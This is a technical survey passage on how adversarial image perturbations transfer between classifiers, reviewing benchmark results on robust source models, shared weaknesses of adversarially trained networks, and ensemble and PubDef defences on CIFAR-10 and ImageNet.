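Most benchmarks of transferred attacks have used only undefended source models. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* also uses defended ones, testing nine attacks and 181 models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The defended models come from RobustBench, and some use defences other than adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the researchers perturbed all 10,000 test images by up to 8/255 and tested them on 12 undefended and 66 defended targets. They generated the attacks on four undefended source models and on the three defended models with the lowest, median and highest accuracy under white-box AutoAttack. The table gives the targets' average error over the nine attacks, in per cent.

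| Source | Undefended targets | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.0 | 12.3 |
| Undefended | 77.4 | 14.8 |
| Defended, least robust | 20.7 | 19.4 |
| Defended, median | 26.8 | 21.3 |
| Defended, most robust | 28.2 | 20.6 |

Attacks made using undefended models raised the defended targets' error by only 2.5 percentage points on average, compared with 9.0 points for attacks made using the median defended model. The gap is wider for the most damaging attack, which is the one an attacker would choose. With undefended sources, that was OPS, which added 4.6 points. With the median defended source, it was VNI-FGSM, a close relative of VMI-FGSM, which added 17.2 points. The researchers conclude that tests with undefended sources alone understate the damage by a factor of up to 3.73.

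That ratio compares the errors added by the attacks. Total error rises by a factor of only 1.7, from 16.9 to 29.5 per cent, because over 12 points of it are present without any attack. By either measure, part of the defended models' apparent resistance came from a mismatch with the source model, but most of it remained when the source was also defended. By comparison, the strongest attack on the undefended targets raised their error to 98.4 per cent.

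The ImageNet results, at a budget of 4/255, follow the same pattern with smaller differences. The best attack on defended targets added 3.7 points with an undefended source and 8.1 points with a defended one.

One attack, LGV, accounts for much of the error that defended sources caused in undefended targets on CIFAR-10. With the most robust source, LGV raised the targets' error to 95.5 per cent, while no other attack raised it above 33 per cent. Without LGV, that source added an average of 13.8 points to the targets' error, compared with 68.8 for undefended sources. LGV first retrains the source at a high learning rate, and the researchers suspect that this removes much of its robustness. This is plausible because Shafahi and colleagues found that retraining a whole robust network on ordinary images left it with almost no robustness. The source may therefore be effectively undefended by the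 time LGV uses it to make adversarial examples.

The researchers also analysed a game in which the attacker picks a defended or undefended source model and the defender picks a defended or undefended target. With VNI-FGSM on CIFAR-10, the defended target has the lower error whichever source the attacker picks. On ImageNet, attacks from a defended source cause 36.4 per cent error in defended targets and 34.8 per cent in undefended ones. The defender's best strategy there is to use an undefended model 21.5 per cent of the time and keep the choice secret, which lowers the expected error by 0.34 points. But these error rates include mistakes made without any attack, and the undefended ImageNet models start with 4.1 points fewer of them. The game also leaves out white-box and query-based attackers, against whom an undefended model would do far worse.

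An earlier experiment suggested that attacks transfer better when the source and target are trained in the same way. Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, combined transferred attacks with queries on CIFAR-10, under a perturbation limit of 0.05, or about 13/255. Untargeted attacks made jointly on three small standard networks fooled an adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues on 10.1 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. The rate rose to 40.7 per cent when the researchers replaced these sources with an adversarially trained DenseNet and ResNet. The same replacement lowered the success rate of targeted attacks on a standard network from 63.6 to 18.4 per cent.

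The standard sources were small LeNets and the robust ones were much deeper, so the comparison changes the architecture as well as the training. But Suya and colleagues had also tried deeper standard sources and found them only slightly better than the small ones.

Adding robust source networks to standard ones did not help. An attack on all five networks together fooled the robust target only 9.5 per cent of the time, about the same as an attack on the three standard networks. Suya and colleagues suggest that the joint attack concentrates on the standard networks because their losses are easier to raise. An attack that adds up the losses follows the largest gradients, which probably come from the standard networks. An attacker who does not know how the target was trained would do better to make separate examples on each kind of source.

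Even the failed examples were useful for attacking the robust target. Suya and colleagues used them as starting points for a query-based attack called AutoZOOM. Examples from the robust sources were better starting points than the original image 95.5 per cent of the time, compared with 73.1 per cent for examples from the standard sources. Examples from the robust sources also reduced the average number of queries per success by 20.5 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent for those from the standard sources. The combined attack fooled the target on 68.7 per cent of the images. The transferred examples alone had fooled it on 40.7 per cent, more than half as many.

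### Are adversarially trained models better sources?

If robust and non-robust features are entangled, attacks made on a robust source network should transfer well. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested this in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, using ResNet-50 sources adversarially trained with $\ell_2$ budgets from 0 to 5. They call a network trained with a budget of 0.1 "slightly robust" because that budget, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph, changes each value by less than a tenth of a pixel level.

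They attacked 1,000 photographs, aiming each at a randomly chosen wrong class. The attack took 300 steps within a limit of 16/255 and combined momentum, random transformations and a loss that directly raises the chosen class's score. The table shows the percentage of attacked photographs that each target model assigned to the chosen class.

| Target | Standard source | Source trained at 0.1 | Source trained at 1 |
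|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6 | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

The first three targets are convolutional networks, and CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with short descriptions. A source trained with a budget of 0.1 was about the best for attacking the convolutional networks, while the source trained at 1 worked better against the two transformers. Success fell at larger budgets. Attacks that use standard sources have improved since 2021, and in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, L2T fooled a ViT more often than any attack in this table did.

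Springer and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to the features each source uses. Standard networks each rely partly on patterns that other networks lack, and slight adversarial training removes many of these. Very robust networks do not use the fragile patterns that most standard networks share, so an attack on a very robust source does not change those patterns. The linear example behaves the same way. At a budget of 1/255, or 0.004, the texture of 0.01 is still worth using, but a quirk that shifts pixels by 0.002 is not. At 8/255, the texture is not worth using either. Crawford and colleagues' measurements also fit this explanation, since most successful attacks on their standard network at 1/255 were close to being bugs that hardly affected other copies.

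Springer and colleagues tested the explanation by comparing features directly. They altered 990 photographs so that the source's last hidden layer responded to each as it would to one of ten other photographs. They then measured the cosine similarity between a target network's responses to the altered photograph and to the one it imitated. For VGG-16, the average was 0.33 with a standard source, 0.53 with a source adversarially trained with a budget of 0.1, and 0.33 with one trained with a budget of 5. For ViT, the corresponding averages were 0.07, 0.20 and 0.09. Similarity peaked at roughly the same budgets as attack success, which supports the idea that slightly robust networks share more features with other networks.

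The effect is much weaker on CIFAR-10. The cosine similarity for VGG-16 rose only from 0.74 with a standard source to 0.75 with sources trained at budgets of 0.03 and 0.05. At a budget of 0.5 it fell to 0.67, and similarity was lower than with a standard source for all ten targets. Sources trained at the usual 8/255 should therefore be poor choices for attacking standard CIFAR-10 models, which is consistent with the results from Suya and colleagues and from the comparison of 181 models.

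Springer and colleagues found that attacks on adversarially trained networks succeeded substantially more often when the source was more robust. Their targets were trained at an $\ell_2$ budget of 3. Examples made on a standard source did not transfer to them, even though the perturbations were larger than those used in the targets' training. The comparison of 181 models found no clear benefit from a more robust source, but it tested this only among sources that were already defended.

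Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, reached a stronger conclusion, that adversarially trained models are better sources against both standard and adversarially trained targets. They collected standard versions of 36 ImageNet architectures and adversarially trained a second version of each. To reduce computation, they used "free" adversarial training, which reuses each batch several times and updates the weights and the perturbation from the same backward pass. They tested transfer from four small architectures to eight larger ones, using both versions of each. The attack, MIG, combines momentum with gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the photograph. The table gives the targets' average accuracy in per cent on 2,000 altered photographs, so lower figures mean better transfer.

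| Source | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6 | 13.2 |

Attacks from adversarially trained sources reduced accuracy more than attacks from standard sources in both columns. The difference was 35 points against adversarially trained targets and 6 points against standard ones. The pattern held when the researchers separated convolutional networks from transformers. Among adversarially trained convolutional networks, target accuracy fell to 9.0 per cent.

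Awad and colleagues tested the adversarially trained targets severely, attacking them at 16/255, eight times the 2/255 budget used in training. White-box PGD at 5/255 already reduced these networks' accuracy to 13 per cent or less. Their clean accuracy was mostly between 57 and 69 per cent, so a large share of the errors in the second column would have occurred without an attack. The result shows that these networks share weaknesses at a budget far beyond their training, but it gives little information about attacks at 2/255.

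The perturbation budget probably also explains most of the disagreement about standard targets. Robust features take larger changes to alter, so an attack on them may achieve little at 4/255 and much more at 16/255. The comparison of 181 models used 4/255 on ImageNet. Undefended sources caused 57.4 per cent error in undefended targets, while the median defended source caused 32.4 per cent. Differences in the attacks may also contribute, since in Li and colleagues' benchmark an adversarially trained source was better than an ordinary one with a basic attack but worse with a strong one.

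Awad and colleagues attribute the better transfer to more meaningful features. They compared standard and adversarially trained versions of DenseNet-121 using integrated gradients, which estimates how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. In a photograph of an ostrich, the adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard one relied on feather texture and background. The explanation agrees with Springer and colleagues' measurements, but a few example photographs are weak evidence for it.

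### Weaknesses that robust models share

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* measures how far robust models are sensitive to the same changes. For each model, it turns the input gradient $g$ into a map with one entry per pixel value:

$$m_i = \begin{cases} \mathrm{sign}(g_i) & \text{if } |g_i| > 10^{-5} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The similarity of two models is the cosine between their maps, averaged over 100 images. For example, gradients of (3, −2, 0.4, 0.1) and (2, −3, 0.2, −4), in units of $10^{-5}$, give the maps (1, −1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, −1), whose cosine is 0.82. Robust models hardly respond to many pixels, and the map ignores these. But because the threshold is fixed, the map depends on the size of the gradient, so two models with the same pattern of sensitivity can have different maps if one is more confident.

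The researchers compared four standard and four adversarially trained classifiers on ImageNet-type photographs. Only the pairs of adversarially trained models were clearly similar. The researchers then tested transfer with untargeted PGD. They preferred a budget of 4/255 because a perturbation of 16/255 might damage the image enough to confuse any model.

| Source and target | Success at 4/255 | Success at 16/255 |
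|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 to three other standard models | 2.8% | 6.2% |
| Standard ResNet-50 to robust ResNet-50 | 0.4% | – |
| Robust ResNet-50 to standard ResNet-50 | 5.6% | – |
| Robust Swin-B to four standard models | – | 78.5% |
| Between different robust models | 5.8% | 37.2% |
| White-box attacks on the robust models | 30.2% | 84.7% |

The second and third rows show that sharing an architecture did not make attacks transfer between a standard and a robust model. The fourth shows that even a basic attack can transfer well when it is crafted on a robust model with a large budget.

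At 4/255, attacks transferred between robust models succeeded only 5.8 per cent of the time, so the study's subtitle, *One Breach Exposes the Family*, is too strong for classifiers at this budget. But white-box attacks on these models succeeded on only 30.2 per cent of images, so transferred attacks were about a fifth as successful. White-box PGD succeeded every time against the standard ResNet-50. If the other standard models are as fragile, attacks transferred between them were less than a thirtieth as successful as white-box attacks. The study uses this ratio of transferred to white-box success rates to compare targets that differ in robustness. The ratio measures how much of a model's weakness other models share, while the plain success rate measures the danger to the model's users.

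At 4/255, OPS, an attack designed to transfer, transferred between robust models about as often as PGD (5.9 against 5.8 per cent). The researchers conclude that the models' shared sensitivity matters more than the design of the attack. But OPS fooled the robust source models only 10.9 per cent of the time, compared with 30.2 per cent for PGD, so it may have been a weaker attack whose successes transferred better. At 16/255, OPS transferred more often than PGD (48.5 against 37.2 per cent).

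The study found similar results for systems that answer questions about images. The researchers kept the language model the same and changed only the visual encoder, which turns an image into numbers for the language model. At 4/255, attacks made with a standard CLIP encoder succeeded at most 0.6 per cent of the time on three robust encoders of the same architecture. Attacks between the robust encoders succeeded 6.0 to 11.8 per cent of the time, compared with 12.8 to 13.8 per cent for white-box attacks. Attacks between two of them, FARE and SimCLIP, succeeded nearly as often as white-box attacks, while attacks to or from the third, TeCoA, succeeded about half as often as white-box attacks. The shared language model may have helped these attacks transfer, but attacks from the standard encoder used the same language model and rarely succeeded.

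Attacks transferred most often between purifiers, which try to remove a perturbation before the image reaches an ordinary classifier. Attacks made through one diffusion-based purifier succeeded 58.0 to 96.2 per cent of the time against eight other purifiers at 4/255. All these systems used the same standard ResNet-50 classifier, and the attacker had its gradients. The test therefore shows that an attacker who knows the classifier can use one purifier to attack another, but an attacker who did not know it would probably do worse.

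A model can be truly more robust than a standard one and still share most of its remaining weaknesses with other robust models. Suppose that an attacker with full access can reduce the correct class's lead by up to 40 in a standard model but by only 5 in a robust one. A transferred attack achieves a share of that reduction that depends on how well the gradients of the source and target models align. The figures below are invented.

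| Source and target | Largest reduction | Share achieved | Leads that the attack overcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard to standard | 40 | 15% | Below 6 |
| Standard to robust | 5 | 5% | Below 0.25 |
| Robust to robust | 5 | 60% | Below 3 |

When attacks are generated on a standard model, the robust model appears almost invulnerable, because it responds little to any perturbation and the attacks alter features it doesn't rely on. Attacks generated on a robust model do alter the features it relies on, but it still responds little to them. Unlike a standard model, it withstands every attack on images where its lead is above 5.

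The training objective may explain why the share would be higher between robust models. Many faint patterns can distinguish cats from dogs, and two standard models may combine them differently. Far fewer patterns remain useful when every pixel can change by 8/255. Two robust models are therefore more likely to depend on the same ones, such as the bright patch, and an attack that dims the patch harms both.

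Adversarially trained models share only some of their weaknesses. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, more than a third of the successful attacks on an adversarially trained network at 8/255 were close to being bugs. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* recommends making the remaining weaknesses differ more between models, for example by training their gradients to point in different directions. That could protect a model from attacks crafted against the other models, but it would not by itself reduce the damage from a direct attack.

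## Can a model be trained so that attacks on other models miss it?

Researchers can train a network to resist most attacks crafted on other networks while keeping it almost as accurate on clean images as an undefended one. One method trains the network on adversarial examples made with other models. Another trains several networks together to have different weaknesses and combines their outputs. White-box attacks still defeat the resulting models on most CIFAR-10 images unless the training also includes ordinary adversarial training. Much of the models' resistance to transferred attacks therefore comes from using different features than other networks use, rather than from using robust ones.

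### Training on attacks made with fixed models

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, started from a flaw in adversarial training with one-step attacks, where the network being trained also provides the gradients for making its adversarial examples. Its training loss can therefore fall either because the network becomes robust or because the loss curves so sharply around each image that a single step finds only harmless perturbations. They found this sharp curvature in an Inception v3 trained this way on ImageNet. At a budget of 16/256, a white-box one-step attack produced 26.6 per cent error, not far above the clean error of 22.0 per cent. One-step adversarial examples made on a standard Inception v4 raised the trained network's error to 36.3 per cent, and a white-box attack that began with a small random step raised it to 64.8 per cent.

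To fix this, they generated some of the adversarial training examples using fixed, pretrained networks. The network in training cannot weaken those attacks by changing its own gradients. In each batch, they replaced half the images with one-step adversarial examples, generated using either the network itself or one of the fixed networks, chosen at random. The table gives error on ImageNet in per cent. The last column is the highest error among 20 attacks generated using three networks that were not used in training, separately or together.

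| Target | Clean images | White-box one-step attack | Strongest transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard training | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3, one-step adversarial training | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| The same, with two fixed sources | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| The same, with three fixed sources | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2, with two fixed sources | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

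Two fixed sources cut the damage from transferred attacks almost in half, from 18.8 points above clean error to 10.4. A third source hardly helped and made the white-box result much worse, because fewer training examples came from the network itself. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the benefit came mainly from separating the attack from the network during training, and that variety of sources added little.

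The method did not protect against stronger white-box attacks. Many-step attacks, and one-step attacks with a random start, caused about as much error as they did when the network was trained without the fixed sources. In one test of transfer between two networks trained with this method, attacks made on the network with three fixed sources did not fool the one with two. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the two networks had trained on attacks from some of the same models, and one-step attacks made on adversarially trained networks had transferred poorly even to undefended ones.

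The Inception ResNet v2 won the first round of a 2017 competition in which other entrants supplied the attacks. It correctly classified 95.3 per cent of the attacked images and 97.9 per cent of the clean ones. The eventual winner, which used a denoising technique, also averaged 95.3 per cent in the final round, but its accuracy fell to 11.8 per cent under some attacks. A defence built on the Inception ResNet v2 was at least 53.6 per cent accurate under every attack.

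Attacks have improved greatly since then. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a model protected by a denoising defence called HGD misclassified 5.9 per cent of images under I-FGSM and 73.6 per cent under GRA, the attack that averages gradients over a neighbourhood. Resistance to the transferred attacks of one period therefore does not reliably predict resistance to later ones.

### PubDef and the choice of public sources

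Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, designed a defence against an attacker who can download public models but cannot train one or send the target many queries. They argued that other security measures, such as secret weights and limits on queries, could deal with stronger attackers. Their training loss is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \sum_i \pi_i \, L(f_\theta(x_i^{adv}), y)\right]$$

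where $x_i^{adv}$ is the image altered by the $i$-th combination of source model and attack, and $\pi_i$ is the weight on that combination. In the simplest version, which worked about as well as any on the CIFAR sets, each training step uses one combination chosen at random. The perturbations do not depend on $\theta$, so the researchers could compute them once before training. They estimate that 50 passes through the data cost about half as much as with ordinary adversarial training.

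They trained only against PGD and chose the source models by training method. For CIFAR-10 they used one standard model, one adversarially trained under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, one adversarially trained under an $\ell_2$ budget, and one trained to withstand corruptions such as blur. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet they left out the $\ell_2$ model because public ones were hard to find.

They then tested the defence with 11 attacks generated on each of 24 public models, 264 combinations in all, and reported accuracy under the most damaging combination. The adversarially trained models in the table have the same architecture as PubDef's. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under the most damaging transferred attack, in per cent.

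| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.3 / 0.0 | 81.5 / 0.0 | 80.4 / 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 85.3 / 68.8 | 68.8 / 32.8 | 63.0 / 36.2 |
| PubDef | 96.1 / 88.6 | 76.2 / 50.8 | 78.6 / 63.0 |

PubDef beat adversarial training on both measures on all three image sets. Its accuracy under the combinations used in training was 90.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, 52.6 on CIFAR-100 and 70.6 on ImageNet, and it was only 1.7, 1.8 and 7.6 points lower under the other combinations. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, however, the researchers had replaced one of their first choices of source model after testing attacks from all the public models. The "unseen" sources therefore influenced the choice of training sources, so CIFAR-10 is the cleanest test.

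Leaving a whole kind of source model out of training is a harder test. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.6 to 60.1 per cent without the $\ell_2$ model and to 56.9 per cent without the corruption-trained one, and the strongest attack then always came from the missing kind. When the researchers picked four sources largely at random, average accuracy was 62.9 per cent, lower than with adversarial training. Training on all 24 models gave accuracy only about one point higher than training on the four deliberately chosen sources. PubDef thus generalises well to new models of the kinds used in training, but much less well to new kinds.

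Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferred perturbations occupy only a few of the many possible directions, so a few source models cover most of them. The average cosine similarity between perturbations made on different models was 0.23 for $\ell_\infty$-trained models and 0.24 for $\ell_2$-trained models, but only 0.04 for standard models. Their hypothesis therefore leaves the generalisation between standard source models largely unexplained.

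White-box PGD reduced PubDef's accuracy to zero. Under Square Attack, a query-based attack, with 1,000 queries per image, PubDef kept 8.8 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 67.3 per cent for an adversarially trained model. On CIFAR-100, PubDef kept 0.3 per cent, less than the undefended model's 1.8 per cent. Adding random noise to the inputs raised PubDef's CIFAR-10 accuracy under this attack to 79.8 per cent, but randomness hampers query-based attacks, so the increase is weak evidence about PubDef's features.

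Such a model can arise in the earlier example of cats and dogs. Suppose the two classes differ in a bright patch and two faint textures, and all the source models use only the first texture. Their attacks reverse that texture and leave the second unchanged. Training on these attacks discourages the network from using the first texture, but it can still rely on the second, which a white-box attack will reverse.

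Sitawarin and colleagues did not attack PubDef from a source model also trained with PubDef, which would have shown whether separately trained PubDef models end up with the same remaining patterns. They do acknowledge that an attacker who trained a private source model might get past the defence. Their 11 attacks also did not include GRA, but this may matter less than it did for HGD, since plain PGD was among the most effective attacks on PubDef.

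### Four ways to make networks differ

An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks, called its members, usually by averaging their probabilities. If an attack fools one member but not the others, the average may still be right. Four training methods are designed to make attacks less likely to fool several members at once, by penalising different kinds of similarity between members.

Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) trains the members of an ensemble to give different outputs. Pang, Xu and colleagues introduced it in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019). They removed the correct class from each member's prediction and rewarded differences between the remaining probabilities. *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries* (2021) gives the measure as the squared volume that the remaining predictions span after each is scaled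 to length one. For a photograph of a cat, the volume is 0 if two members give all their remaining probability to "dog", and 1 if one gives it to "dog" and the other to "frog". This measure does not stop a single perturbation from lowering both members' scores for "cat".

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) used a gradient alignment loss (GAL), which penalises the cosine similarity between ensemble members' input gradients, to reduce the number of perturbations that harm several members at once.

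DVERGE acts on non-robust features. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, first look for a perturbation that makes one member respond to a picture as if it were a different one. Let $x$ be a photograph of a dog, $x_s$ a photograph of a cat with label $y_s$, and $f_j^l$ the response of member $j$'s layer $l$. The altered cat is

$$x'_j = \arg\min_z \left\|f_j^l(z) - f_j^l(x)\right\|_2^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \leq \epsilon$$

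It still looks like the cat, but member $j$ responds to it much as it does to the dog. Every other member $i$ then learns to call it a cat, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j \neq i} L_i(x'_j, y_s)\right]$$

The members take turns training, so each learns from attacks on its partners' current versions, whereas the source models in ensemble adversarial training stay fixed. Member $i$ can lower this loss by using robust features, or fragile ones that member $j$ does not use. Yang and colleagues want member $i$ to use some of these fragile features because they help accuracy on clean inputs.

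*TRS*, by a different group led by another Yang, penalises both similar gradients and a lack of smoothness, the two properties in its bounds on transfer. For members with losses $L_1$ and $L_2$, the penalty is

$$\lambda_a \left|\cos(\nabla_x L_1, \nabla_x L_2)\right| + \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat{x} - x\|_\infty \leq r} \left(\|\nabla L_1(\hat{x})\|_2 + \|\nabla L_2(\hat{x})\|_2\right)$$

The training loss adds this penalty, averaged over all pairs of members, to the members' average cross-entropy. The absolute value matters because GAL's penalty is lowest when two models' gradients point in opposite directions, and the models then contradict each other. The other term reduces the largest gradients within a distance $r$ of the image.

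### How the ensembles perform on CIFAR-10

Yang and colleagues trained ensembles of three small ResNets and measured how often PGD examples made on one member fooled another, at a perturbation budget of 0.03 (about 8/255). In the ensemble trained with ADP, 60 to 70 per cent of attacks transferred between members. With GAL, attacks transferred between two of the three members more than 80 per cent of the time. With DVERGE, only 3 to 6 per cent transferred. But in a five-member DVERGE ensemble trained with larger perturbations, attacks made on one member fooled another 79 per cent of the time.

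They then tested whole ensembles against adversarial examples made on other ensembles. Each test image had 30 adversarial versions, made with several attacks on three source ensembles. An image counted as correct only if the target classified all 30 versions correctly. The table shows percentage accuracy for ensembles of eight models at the same perturbation limit.

| Training | Clean images | Standard sources | Same-method sources | White-box PGD |
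|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.0 |
| ADP | 93.4 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| GAL | 92.4 | 21.7 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| DVERGE | 91.1 | 65.0 | 32.0 | 10.7 |
| Adversarial | 79.4 | 74.9 | – | 48.9 |
| DVERGE and adversarial | 85.0 | 76.8 | – | 40.8 |

Against attacks made on normally trained models, DVERGE comes within ten points of adversarial training's accuracy, and it is far more accurate on clean images. Attacks made on separately trained DVERGE ensembles cut its accuracy in half, and attacking the ensemble itself removes most of the rest. The members of an ensemble differ because they trained together, but a second ensemble trained the same way apparently acquires many of the same weaknesses. The low transfer rates between members of one ensemble would not have revealed these shared weaknesses.

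ADP is more accurate under white-box attacks than under transferred attacks, which is a sign of gradient masking. In their study of adaptive attacks, where ADP appears as "Ensemble Diversity", Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy to zero. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that earlier tests of ADP used white-box attacks such as FGSM, not a source model trained to imitate the defence.

*TRS* reports white-box results at smaller budgets. Under PGD at 0.01, a TRS ensemble kept 50.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 37.1 for DVERGE, 9.0 for ADP and 8.3 for GAL. At 0.02, TRS fell to 15.1 per cent and DVERGE to 10.5. Much of TRS's robustness came from smoothness. Perpendicular gradients alone, as described earlier, left no accuracy, and a version that also flattened the gradients, but only at the image itself, kept 15.7 per cent at 0.01. DVERGE did better than TRS against one-step attacks,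 keeping 63.8 per cent accuracy at 0.02 compared with 44.2 for TRS.

### When fragile members protect an ensemble

Suppose three members of an ensemble each classify an image correctly, with the correct class leading the nearest wrong class by a score of 4. An attack on one member lowers its lead by 10 and leaves the others unchanged. That member is now wrong by 6, but the average lead is still 0.67, so the ensemble is right. The same attack method, applied to each member separately, could defeat them all, so low transfer shows only that the attacks on different members differ.

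An attacker who knows the whole ensemble can look for one perturbation that harms all the members. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, if the members are linear and their gradients are perpendicular and equally long, the best perturbation lowers each of the $N$ leads by $10/\sqrt{N}$. Each lead falls by 5.8 with three members, which makes them all wrong, but by only 3.5 with eight, which leaves them all right. Different weaknesses can therefore give an ensemble some real robustness, but that robustness grows slowly with the number of members. If a direct attack could lower a lead by 40, the ensemble would need more than 100 members.

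Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, perpendicular gradients may give no protection. Suppose each of the three members uses its own third of the pixels. Their gradients are then perpendicular, and an attack on one has no effect on the others. But the budget applies to each pixel separately, so an attacker can change all the pixels at once and lower every member's lead by the full 10.

DVERGE's results fall between these cases. At a perturbation size of 0.01, its white-box accuracy rose from 37.4 per cent with three ensemble members to 56.5 per cent with eight. At 0.03, it rose from 2.2 to 10.7 per cent. Some of that protection may come from the individual members, because training on perturbations aimed at early layers made each one noticeably harder to attack directly.

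An ensemble of fragile members is therefore most useful when the attacker has neither its weights nor a similar ensemble, and when each outside attack fools only a minority of the members. In the example with leads of 4 and losses of 10, an attack that fools two of the three members makes the average wrong.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) tested another way of using an ensemble, which is to pick one member at random for each input. In ensembles of three ResNets trained with ADP, DVERGE or TRS, members withstood attacks made on one another, but none was robust to attacks on itself. (Yang and colleagues, who published the ADP models, had measured high transfer between ADP's members, so the attack settings probably differed.) ARC, an attack designed for randomised ensembles, lowered accuracy more than the standard APGD attack did for all three methods, and much more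 for DVERGE and TRS. Earlier tests with APGD had therefore overstated how much random selection helps.

### Later tests and successors

Sitawarin and colleagues attacked DVERGE and TRS with their 264 combinations of source model and attack, many of which used defended source models. On CIFAR-10, DVERGE kept only 33.4 per cent accuracy and TRS only 30.1 per cent. Adding adversarial training raised these figures to 59.6 and 66.7 per cent, still below the 68.8 per cent of a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, TRS with adversarial training kept 39.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 32.8 per cent for the single network. DVERGE was difficult to train on CIFAR-100 and reached only 6.3 per cent accuracy on clean images.

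They also applied the TRS penalty to one new network and a set of fixed public models, to make the new network's gradients differ from those of the public models. The new network kept 49.9 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.6 per cent for PubDef, which trains directly on the transferred attacks.

In eight-member ensembles, combining DVERGE with adversarial training gave clean accuracy 5.6 points higher than adversarial training alone, but accuracy under white-box PGD attacks was 8.1 points lower. Yang and colleagues attribute this tradeoff to limited capacity, since a network that learns more fragile features has less room for robust ones.

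Later methods mostly develop the same ideas. *LOTOS* (2024) makes the members of an ensemble differ layer by layer. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (December 2025) reviews this work and describes two further directions. One is adversarial training against a variety of public models. The other is to use faster but weaker attacks while making the ensemble members' internal representations differ.

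## Does hybrid training with random feedback produce features that resist transfer?

Changing only the training rule can also make a network more resistant to transferred attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021) replaced part of backpropagation with a random error signal. They used no adversarial examples in training, yet attacks made on an ordinary network fooled the new one less often. Their experiments show that the new network's features differ from an ordinary network's, but do not establish their conclusion that the method builds "robust features", and one of their tests suggests that the features are not robust.

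### Backpropagation, feedback alignment and DFA

Let layer $l$ of a network compute $a_l = W_l h_{l-1} + b_l$ and pass on $h_l = \sigma(a_l)$, where $\sigma$ is a function such as the ReLU. Training changes the weights $W_l$ in proportion to $-\delta_l h_{l-1}^\top$, where $\delta_l$ is the layer's error signal. At the output, with softmax and cross-entropy, the error signal $e$ is the list of predicted probabilities minus the correct ones (1 for the right class and 0 for the rest). Three training rules differ in how they compute the signal for the layers below:

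$$\text{Backpropagation:}\quad \delta_l = \left(W_{l+1}^\top \delta_{l+1}\right) \odot \sigma'(a_l)$$

$$\text{Feedback alignment:}\quad \delta_l = \left(B_{l+1}\, \delta_{l+1}\right) \odot \sigma'(a_l)$$

$$\text{DFA:}\quad \delta_l = \left(B_l\, e\right) \odot \sigma'(a_l)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication of two lists, and $\sigma'$ is the slope of $\sigma$. Backpropagation gives the exact gradient because it sends the error back through the same weights that produced the output. Neuroscientists doubt that a brain could do this, because its connections run one way, so it would need a second set that always matched the first. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues therefore replaced the transposed weights with fixed random matrices $B$, a rule they called feedback alignment. In 2016, Arild Nøkland proposed direct feedback alignment (DFA), which also uses fixed random matrices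 but sends the output error straight to each layer.

For example, suppose the first of two classes is correct and a network gives it a probability of 0.6, so that $e = (-0.4, 0.4)$. The layer below has two units, and the weights on them are (3, 0) for the first class and (0, 1) for the second. If we ignore the slopes of the activation functions, backpropagation sends the units error signals of −1.2 and 0.4. If the rows of $B$ are (1, −1) and (−2, 1), DFA sends −0.8 and 1.2. Both rules raise the first unit and lower the second, which makes the correct class more probable, but DFA lowers the second unit three times as much as backpropagation does.

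Random feedback could just as easily have the wrong sign at first. Learning still works because the forward weights gradually turn towards the feedback. Take a linear network with one output, $\hat{y} = w \cdot Wx$, a squared loss with error $e = \hat{y} - y$, a learning rate $\eta$ and a random feedback vector $b$ in place of $w$. The first update changes $W$ by $-\eta e\, b x^\top$, so the hidden units' response to the same image changes by $-\eta e \|x\|^2 b$. The next update changes $w$ by $-\eta e'$ times that response, where $e'$ is the new error. The part that comes from the first update is

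$$\eta^2\, e\, e' \|x\|^2\, b$$

which points along $b$ as long as the error keeps its sign. After many such steps $w$ resembles $b$, and the random signal approximates the true one.

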